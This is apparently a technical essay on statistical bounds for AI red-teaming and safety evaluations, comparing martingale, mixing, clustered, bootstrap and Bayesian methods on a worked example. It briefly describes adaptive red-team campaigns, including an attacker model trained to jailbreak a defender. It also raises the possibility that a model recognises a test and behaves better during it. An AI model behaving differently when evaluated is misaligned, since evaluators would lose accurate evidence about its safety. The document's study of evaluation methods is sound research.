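In 1975, David Freedman published a version of Bernstein's inequality that uses variances and allows each trial to depend on the past in any way. It applies to martingales, which are running totals whose expected next change is zero, such as a gambler's winnings in a fair game.

To apply it to an attack, let Yₜ be 1 if attempt t succeeds and 0 otherwise. Let pₜ be the chance that it succeeds given everything that happened before, including the attacker's choice of what to try. The difference Yₜ − pₜ then has expected value zero at every step, however cleverly the attacker uses earlier results. In the form given by Tropp (2011), in *Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales*, the inequality becomes

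$$P\left(\text{for some } n:\ \sum_{t=1}^{n}(Y_t-p_t)\ge a\ \text{ and }\ \sum_{t=1}^{n}p_t(1-p_t)\le v\right)\le\exp\left(-\frac{a^2}{2v+2a/3}\right).$$

The same bound holds for errors in the other direction. When the trials are independent, it reduces to the usual Bernstein inequality.

The proof replaces the product step that requires independence. For any positive λ, we subtract a correction proportional to pₜ(1 − pₜ) from λ(Yₜ − pₜ) and exponentiate the result. With the right correction, this factor has an expected value of at most 1 given the past. The running product of these factors therefore also has an expected value of at most 1, even if we stop when the total error first reaches a. The product is large at that moment, which is unlikely because a non-negative quantity with a small expected value is rarely large. The inequality needs no mixing because the proof never assumes that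 the influence of past attempts fades.

In practice nobody knows v, because it depends on the unknown chances pₜ. For 0/1 outcomes, the same argument gives a simpler bound. Choose λ before the attack starts and let kₙ be the number of successes in the first n attempts. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}p_t\le\frac{\lambda k_n+\ln(1/\delta)}{n\,(1-e^{-\lambda})}\quad\text{for every } n.$$

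With 100 successes in 10,000 attempts and λ = 0.24, the upper limit is 1.27%, compared with 1.25% for independent trials. With no successes, the limit approaches the familiar 3/n as λ grows. Adaptation by the attacker therefore reduces precision very little.

The drawback is that Freedman's inequality bounds the average success chance of the attacks actually made, a random quantity that varies between attack sequences. Suppose an attacker fails 499 times, then discovers at attempt 500 a method that always works. If the attacker stops there, the measured success rate is 0.2%. If the attacker repeats the method until attempt 1,000, it is about 50%. Both rates can be accurate for their own sequences, but they depend on the attacker's choices as well as on the model.

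The persistent-failure example shows the same thing. In a clean run of 1,000 turns, the chance of failure at each turn was 0.002, so an upper limit of 0.3% on that run's average chance of failure is correct. The next run may still fail at nearly every turn, because dependence between turns makes this average vary from run to run instead of widening the error bar around it.

### Stopping when the results look clear

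Red-teamers often stop when they find a serious failure, or when they have found none for a long time. This makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable even when trials are independent. If an evaluator computes an ordinary 95% interval at five evenly spaced points during testing, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is about 14%. That chance approaches 100% if the evaluator keeps testing and checking indefinitely.

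Freedman's inequality holds "for some n", so it covers every stopping point at which the variance total is still below v. A confidence sequence extends this to a series of intervals that are all correct at once with, for example, 95% probability, so the evaluator can look at the results after every trial and stop for any reason. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) constructs such sequences for the running average of the conditional chances, which is also the target in Freedman's inequality. These sequences require neither independence nor a common failure rate.

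*Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (2018) shows that many bounds for a fixed sample size extend to all sample sizes with no loss at one size chosen in advance, though they are looser at other sizes. The bound with λ is similar, since λ = 0.24 is a good choice for about 100 successes but a poor one for none, where the bound is about 14/n. *False discovery proportion envelopes with m-consistency* (2023) keeps the bound reasonably tight throughout by dividing time into segments, tuning Freedman's inequality to each and splitting the allowed error among them. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) gives intervals that allow the average chance to change in any way over time.

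None of these methods predicts the next attack. As Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) explain in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, past trials contain no information about the next one if the chance of success can change arbitrarily between trials. A useful forecast requires some restriction on how that chance can change.

Their own problem has such a restriction. They want to know the probability that the next agent session will contain a kind of failure testers haven't seen. Each session is a complete run on an independently drawn task. This probability can only fall as testers collect examples, so an upper limit from earlier sessions also applies to later ones.

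The method resembles a series of bets against the claim that this chance is still above some level u. The bettor gains money after each session without a new kind of failure and loses money after each new kind. If the claim is true, the bets don't favour the bettor, so the money has at most a 5% probability of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. In a test on records of real coding sessions, with failures sorted into 538 categories, testers could stop after an average of 3,045 sessions with an upper limit on the chance below 10%. In a variant, a cheap, imperfect labeller judged every session and testers checked only a sample against ground-truth labels. This reduced the number of ground-truth labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

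Li and colleagues also allow testers to choose tasks adaptively, as long as the tester knows the probability of choosing each one. The analysis gives more weight to tasks that the tester chose less often than users would. A program that picks tasks at random can record its probabilities, but a human red-teamer who follows a hunch can't. The weights also depend on how often users would choose each task, and nobody knows how often future attackers will try each method.

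### Campaigns and the loss of diversity

Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, however many probes it contains, while under Freedman's inequality every probe seems to count. The two counts bound different quantities. If 100 adaptive probes in one campaign all fail, the average success chance of those probes is below 3% at 95% confidence. But the campaign is only one observation of whether a new campaign would succeed, so the upper bound on that chance, at the same confidence, is 95%. Kaur's count is the right one for claims about how the model will withstand future attackers, because those claims concern new campaigns.

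Each new campaign needs a different operator or random seed, and if the second team reads the first team's notes, the two campaigns are not independent. Five independent campaigns without a success give an upper limit of 45% on the chance that the next one succeeds, and lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 campaigns without a success. Automated attackers can run that many, but using teams of human experts would usually cost too much.

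Kaur offers a way to learn more from a few campaigns. Suppose a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A failed campaign is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. If the dangerous model fails on 0.1% of prompts and the acceptable one on 0.05%, a passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to provide equally strong evidence. But if the campaign succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one failed campaign in the first case.

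To know the first of these rates, evaluators have to run the same campaign against a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often their attacks succeed against them. A failed campaign would also be less informative than the calculation implies if the model recognises the test and behaves better during it.

Attacks can become more alike as a campaign goes on. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one language model to attack another, rewarding it only for success, and trained the defending model on the successful attacks. Tava ran this process three times from the same starting models and measured diversity as the average distance between numerical representations of attacks with the same goal. After 12 rounds, diversity had fallen by 37% to 39%. Part of the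 drop came from attacks getting longer. Among attacks of similar length, diversity fell by 28% to 32%, with wider error bars.

Over the same period, the attacker's first-attempt success rate against the original defender rose from at most 4% of the goals to between 58% and 85% after 12 rounds. The success rate therefore changed throughout the campaign, which rules out stationarity, while the attacks became less varied. This loss of diversity does not directly estimate the effective sample size, because two attacks with different wording can exploit the same weakness.

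The three campaigns also ended with different mixes of successful attacks. By the last update, one family of strategies accounted for 79% of successful attacks in the first campaign but only 32% in the third. An evaluator who saw only the first campaign would have learned much about one weakness and little about the others, and thousands more attacks from that trained attacker would mostly have exposed the same weakness.

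Tava ended training partly for budget reasons and after seeing checkpoints where the diversity loss looked clear. The paper calls its intervals nominal because their stated 95% confidence doesn't account for the choice of when to stop. A confidence sequence could have accounted for that choice within each campaign, but there would still have been only three campaigns. If a new model withstood three independent campaigns of this kind, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that a fourth would succeed would be 63%.

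## One evaluation analysed with each method

Three campaigns are too few for a useful bound, but the worked example has 500 prompts, which we can treat as independent draws from all prompts of this kind. Version A has 100 failures in 10,000 trials and an intraclass correlation ρ of 0.5, and version B has no failures. Each calculation below gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate across all such prompts.

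### Bernstein's inequality on trials and on prompts

Setting Bernstein's bound equal to 0.05 and using ln 20 ≈ 3.0 gives an equation for the error ε:

$$n\varepsilon^2 = 3.0\left(2s^2+\tfrac{2}{3}B\varepsilon\right).$$

If all 10,000 trials were independent, n would be 10,000, s² would be 0.0099 and B would be 1. The solution is ε = 0.25 percentage points, so the upper limit for version A is 1.25%. This limit is valid for the failure rate on these 500 prompts but not for the population.

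For the population, we apply the same equation to the 500 prompt averages. The variance of one average is 0.0099 × 10.5/20 = 0.0052, where 10.5 is the design effect. With n = 500, ε is 1.0 point and the upper limit is 2.0%. (The ±1.4 points in the section on repeated runs came from a two-sided bound and the slightly looser two-term formula.)

Both results treat the estimated variance as the true variance, which is a little optimistic because a higher failure rate would also mean a higher variance. If we recalculate the variance for each candidate failure rate and keep ρ at 0.5, the limits rise to about 1.29% and 2.4%.

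We can also avoid assuming a value for ρ. Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 paper contains a sharper form of his inequality, which holds for any independent quantities between 0 and 1. If their true mean is p, the probability that the average of K of them is at most q, for q below p, is no more than

$$\exp\left(-K\left[q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right]\right).$$

For version A, K is 500 and q is 0.01. The bound falls to 5% when p is 2.5%, so 2.5% is an upper limit however correlated the runs of one prompt are. For version B, q is 0 and the formula becomes (1 − p)^500, which gives the clustered zero-failure bound of 0.6%. The naive bound from 10,000 independent trials was 0.03%, twenty times lower.

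### The three mixing bounds

With the results file sorted by prompt, β(20) is zero, so blocks of τ = 20 rows incur no penalty. Theorem 1 of Mirzaei and colleagues, as printed and with c = 1, gives an error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\cdot 20\cdot 0.0052}{10{,}000}\,(1+2\ln 40)}+\frac{8\cdot 20}{3\cdot 10{,}000}\ln 40 = 0.013+0.020=0.033.$$

The upper limit for version A is therefore 4.3%. This bound is two-sided, so it also covers overestimates, but an evaluator who wants only an upper limit doesn't need that. Subtracting ½ from every outcome halves the second term and lowers the limit to 3.3%.

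The calculation again treats the variance as known. Theorems 2 and 3 estimate it from the log, but their last terms alone are

$$\frac{32\cdot 20}{3\cdot 10{,}000}\ln 80 = 0.093 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{22\cdot 20}{10{,}000}\ln 80=0.193,$$

or about 9 and 19 percentage points. The full upper limits for version A are about 12% and 22%. (Theorem 3 assumes a stationary sequence, which the sorted file is not. Its proof uses stationarity only to give all the blocks the same distribution, and blocks that line up with the prompts have that property.) For version B the estimated variance is zero, so the last terms are the whole bound.

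Keeping one trial per block works much better for version B. It leaves 500 independent trials without a failure, which gives a limit of 0.6%, the same as before. In this example, the β-mixing argument amounts to treating prompts as the independent units, but takes more steps.

For the φ-mixing bound we use Samson's inequality with the corrected constant K = 1 + Σ√φ(k). In the sorted file φ(k) is at most 1 for the first 19 gaps and zero after that, so K is at most 20. With outcomes shifted to lie between −½ and ½, the equation for ε is

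$$10{,}000\,\varepsilon^2=3.0\left(32\cdot 20\cdot 0.0099+2\cdot 20^2\cdot\tfrac12\,\varepsilon\right),$$

which gives ε = 13 points and an upper limit of about 14%. However, the corrected version also assumes stationarity, so this number isn't guaranteed for the sorted file. Rio's inequality doesn't need that assumption and gives about 24%.

The 500 prompt averages are independent and have the same distribution, so they are stationary, every φ(k) is zero and K is 1. Samson's inequality then gives a valid limit of 4.5%. This is more than twice the limit from Bernstein's inequality on the same averages, because Samson's constants allow for dependence, which these averages don't have.

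The sharp α-mixing inequalities of Merlevède, Peligrad and Rio give no numerical bound here, because their constant C has no published value and knowing that the dependence ends after 19 rows doesn't determine it. The explicit corollary in the same paper gives an error bound of more than 100 percentage points for this evaluation.

### Clustered standard errors

Evaluators rarely use any of these inequalities. The method Miller recommends for questions that come in groups is the clustered standard error, which economists and other social scientists have long used:

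$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}}d_i\,d_j}.$$

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, and dᵢ is the outcome of trial i minus the overall failure rate. The sum adds the products of these deviations for every pair of runs of the same prompt. If the runs of a prompt tend to fail together, these products are mostly positive and the error grows.

A quicker calculation gives nearly the same result. It sums the deviations within each prompt, squares each total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. Suppose that in version A ten prompts each fail in ten of their 20 runs. Each of these prompts has a total of 10 − 0.2 = 9.8, and each of the other 490 has a total of −0.2. The squares sum to 980, so the clustered standard error is 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary one. Adding 1.645 clustered standard errors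 to the measured rate gives an upper limit of 1.5%.

The correction is often large in real benchmarks too. Miller computed the clustered and ordinary errors for Anthropic models on three capability tests. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same 250 maths questions in ten languages. The design-effect formula then gives a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of one question.

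The limit of 1.5% relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent quantities is approximately normal. But only ten of the 500 prompts contain failures, and those ten determine almost the whole variance estimate. If a sample includes only five or six failing prompts, both the measured rate and its standard error are too low. Suppose that 2% of prompts in the population fail half the time and the rest never fail, so the true rate is 1%. The clustered upper limit then falls below 1% in about 10% of evaluations, twice as often as it should.

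Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the method on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. With small samples of clustered questions, clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow.

They point out a worse problem, which is that the standard error is zero when every outcome is the same. For version B, both the ordinary and the clustered interval therefore run from 0% to 0%. An evaluator who reported this would be claiming to know that the model never fails.

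### Resampling whole prompts

The cluster bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. For version A, the analyst draws 500 prompts with replacement from the original 500, keeps all 20 runs of each, and calculates the failure rate. The analyst repeats this several thousand times and takes the 95th percentile of the rates as the upper limit. The number of failing prompts in a simulated sample is usually between 4 and 17, and its 95th percentile is 15, so the limit is again about 1.5%.

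This method is easy to use and doesn't require a formula for the score's variance. Zhou and colleagues recommend it for repeated runs, and *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a Python function for it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses it for tests of self-interest and acceptance of oversight. Each test has 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, and Kaplan resamples the 30 questions, not the 180 paraphrases.

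Resampling can't create variation that the sample lacks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the consequences on real benchmark results by repeatedly drawing small test sets from a larger pool and checking how often the intervals contained the pool's score. The first four rows below come from school maths problems that share templates, and the others from coding tasks that share repositories:

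| Test set | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 problems each | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 problems each | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 problems each | 85% |
| 8 repositories, 5 tasks each | 91% |
| 4 repositories, 10 tasks each | 82% |
| 2 repositories, 20 tasks each | 53% |
| 1 repository, 40 tasks | 0% |

With one repository, every simulated sample contains only that repository, so the interval has zero width. The coverage for many templates is probably somewhat overstated, because Qiu drew them without replacement from a limited pool, which makes the scores vary less than they would with an unlimited population.

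Qiu's alternative is to take ρ from earlier results and widen the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. For the average success rate, this restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated test sets. For the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, coverage was only 76% with ten templates. Safety tests that count a prompt as failed if any of several attempts gets through may have the same problem.

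Neither version of the method gives a useful interval when no trials fail. Every resample of version B has a failure rate of zero, so the interval has zero width, and multiplying that width by any factor leaves it at zero.

### Beta-binomial and hierarchical models

For version B, the beta-binomial model gives a limit if we assume a value for ρ. Under this model, a random prompt passes all m runs with probability

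$$\prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{(1-\rho)(1-p)+j\rho}{1-\rho+j\rho}.$$

With ρ = 0.5 and 20 runs, this is about 1 − 3.6p when p is small. All 500 prompts pass with probability of about exp(−1,800p), which equals 5% when p is 0.17%. Other values of ρ give other limits. The last column shows the limit for the least favourable distribution with the same ρ, from the section on repeated runs:

| Assumed ρ | Beta-binomial limit | Least favourable distribution |
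|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.043% | 0.047% |
| 0.25 | 0.09% | 0.15% |
| 0.59 | 0.20% | 0.35% |
| 0.74 | 0.29% | 0.44% |

The values 0.59 and 0.74 are the lowest and the median correlations that Zhou and colleagues found in coding tasks. Over the range in the table, the beta-binomial limit changes almost sevenfold.

The beta shape also matters in version A, where it biases the estimate. If ten prompts fail in half of their runs and the rest never fail, a maximum-likelihood fit puts the failure rate at about 0.7%, although the model failed in 1% of trials. Under the fitted beta distribution, prompts with any failures would average about seven failures each, and two or three of the ten would fail only once. The actual average is ten. The 95% upper limit from this fit is about 1.3%, hardly more than the limit that ignored clustering. Testing more prompts of the same kind would narrow the interval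 but not remove the bias.

An analyst can detect this misfit by comparing the observed failure counts per prompt with those the model predicts, except in version B, which has no counts to compare.

A Bayesian analysis puts a prior distribution on ρ instead of assuming a single value. Bowyer and colleagues combine the beta-binomial model with a uniform prior on the success rate and a prior on ρ whose median is 0.59. Their model gives upper limits of about 1.4% for version A and 0.34% for version B. The limit for version B is lower than the guaranteed 0.6% mainly because the prior on ρ assigns only a 5% probability to ρ above 0.95. This makes the prior unsuitable for an evaluator who thinks most prompts either always or never fail.

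In their simulations of clustered questions, this was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. But its average coverage had to be right, because the simulated data came from the same distributions that the analysis used as priors. They also ran more informative tests with mismatched priors, and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than those based on the central limit theorem. Still, a benchmark of at most 100 questions can't show how the method performs at failure rates well below 1%.

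Bowyer and colleagues also write that they know of no readily available frequentist method for clustered data. Hoeffding's inequality applied to prompt averages is such a method, at least when every prompt has the same number of runs, although its limits are wider.

Hierarchical models extend the same idea to more levels. For example, the log-odds of failure can be the sum of an overall level, an effect for the prompt's template and an effect for the prompt itself. Effects at each level come from a common distribution whose spread the model estimates. This pulls the estimate for a template with few trials towards the average, and it handles clusters of unequal size without special corrections. In 2025 Lennart Luettgau and colleagues published HiBayES, a framework for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models to AI evaluations. Such models are useful for finding out whether templates, prompts or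 runs contribute most of the variation. But if no template has any failures, the priors on the spreads largely determine the upper limit.

### Results and guarantees

The limits in this table are for the failure rate over all prompts of this kind, except in the first row. "Guaranteed" means that, if the assumptions hold, the stated confidence holds for 500 prompts, not just approximately or for very large samples.

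| Method | Assumptions beyond independent prompts | Version A | Version B | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent trials: Bernstein for A, zero-failure bound for B | Prompts fixed, variance known for A | 1.25% | 0.03% | Yes, for these 500 prompts only |
| Prompts as units: Bernstein for A, zero-failure bound for B | Variance known for A | 2.0% | 0.6% | Yes |
| Hoeffding's sharper form, on prompt averages | None | 2.5% | 0.6% | Yes |
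| β-mixing blocks, Theorem 1 (two-sided) | Sorted rows, variance known | 4.3% | No limit without a variance | Yes |
| β-mixing blocks, Theorem 2 (two-sided) | Sorted rows | 12% | 9% | Yes |
| β-mixing blocks, Theorem 3 (two-sided) | Sorted rows, identically distributed blocks | 22% | 19% | Yes |
| φ-mixing, Samson on prompt averages | Variance known | 4.5% | No limit without a variance | Yes |
| α-mixing, Merlevède and colleagues | Sorted rows, value of C | None | None | Yes, but with an unknown constant |
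| Clustered standard error | Many prompts with failures | 1.5% | 0% | No |
| Cluster bootstrap | Many prompts with failures | 1.5% | 0% | No |
| Beta-binomial | Beta-shaped rates; ρ assumed to be 0.5 for B | 1.3% | 0.17% | For B, if the assumptions are exactly right |
| Bayesian beta-binomial | The same shape, plus priors | 1.4% | 0.34% | Only on average over the priors |

For version A, an evaluator could reasonably report the clustered limit of 1.5% as an approximation and 2.5% as a limit that doesn't depend on ρ or assume a normal distribution. None of the mixing bounds improves on 2.5%. For version B, 0.6% is the only limit in the table below 9% that holds for the population without assumptions about how failure rates vary between prompts.

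### The claim that standard errors are 40% to 60% too small

Kaplan cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. That figure comes from Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, and does not measure the clustering of repeated runs.

In Messing's safety experiment, four models answered 36 prompts from the AILuminate benchmark, leaving 141 responses after three exclusions. Three judge models then rated each response as safe or unsafe under five wordings of the judging instructions and three temperatures, eight times each. Disagreement between judges about particular responses was the largest source of variation, at 44% of the total. The wording of the instructions explained less than 5%. The usual standard error was 43% smaller than one that included all these sources,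 and its intervals had 80% coverage instead of 93%.

The other end of the range comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the usual error estimate was 57% too small. But that comparison includes variation from the choice of model, which isn't an error in any one model's score. For each model's own score, the usual interval still had 93% coverage.

The range therefore can't serve as a general correction for repeated runs. In version A, clustering alone makes the naive standard error about 69% too small, and disagreement between judges would add to that shortfall. Messing also cautions that the shares of variance depend on how common failures are. Even the fuller analysis omits part of the clustering, because the four models answered the same prompts and the statistical model has a term for the hazard category but none for the shared prompt.

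Messing's simulations support the more general conclusion that an interval that leaves out variation from the choice of judge becomes less reliable as the benchmark grows, because adding prompts doesn't shrink that variation. Neither clustered standard errors nor resampling prompts corrects this when a single judge scored every trial.

### What a reader needs to redo the analysis

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for each category of harm. The most relevant fields record the unit that counts as a trial, the exact numbers of trials and failures counted in that unit, the number of runs per prompt and the intraclass correlation. Kaur asks for an exact binomial limit calculated from these counts and a separate limit that allows for clustering. Other fields cover the evidence needed to interpret a clean result, such as how often the same attack succeeds against a model known to have the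 dangerous capability.

For version B, an evaluator who treats runs as the unit would enter 0 failures in 10,000 trials and a binomial limit of 0.03% in the template. With prompts as the unit, the entries would be 0 failures in 500 trials and a limit of 0.6%. The template requires independent trials, so only the prompt-level entries are correct for a claim about new prompts. The template also allows an upper limit on ρ in place of an estimate. Without outside evidence, the limit on ρ has to be 1, and the beta-binomial calculation then also gives 0.6%.

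For version A, a reader who knows only that there were 100 failures in 10,000 trials, with 20 runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, can calculate the design effect and the Bernstein limits but can't run the bootstrap or discover that the beta-binomial model fits badly. Both become possible if the evaluator also reports that 490 prompts had no failures and ten had ten each. If prompts share templates, the evaluator can publish one row per prompt with an anonymous template label, the number of runs and the number of failures, without revealing any harmful prompts or responses.

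A few further details affect the result but have no field of their own in Kaur's template:

- how the evaluator chose the prompts, and from what larger set
- the judge's error rates on a sample with human labels
- the model version and the order and times of the runs
- whether any responses came from a cache.

Current disclosures contain much less than this. Kaur reviewed nine public documents and found exact counts for only one harm rate. A reader could calculate only a simple binomial interval from those counts. Without information on the dependence between trials, the reader couldn't tell whether that interval should be three times as wide.
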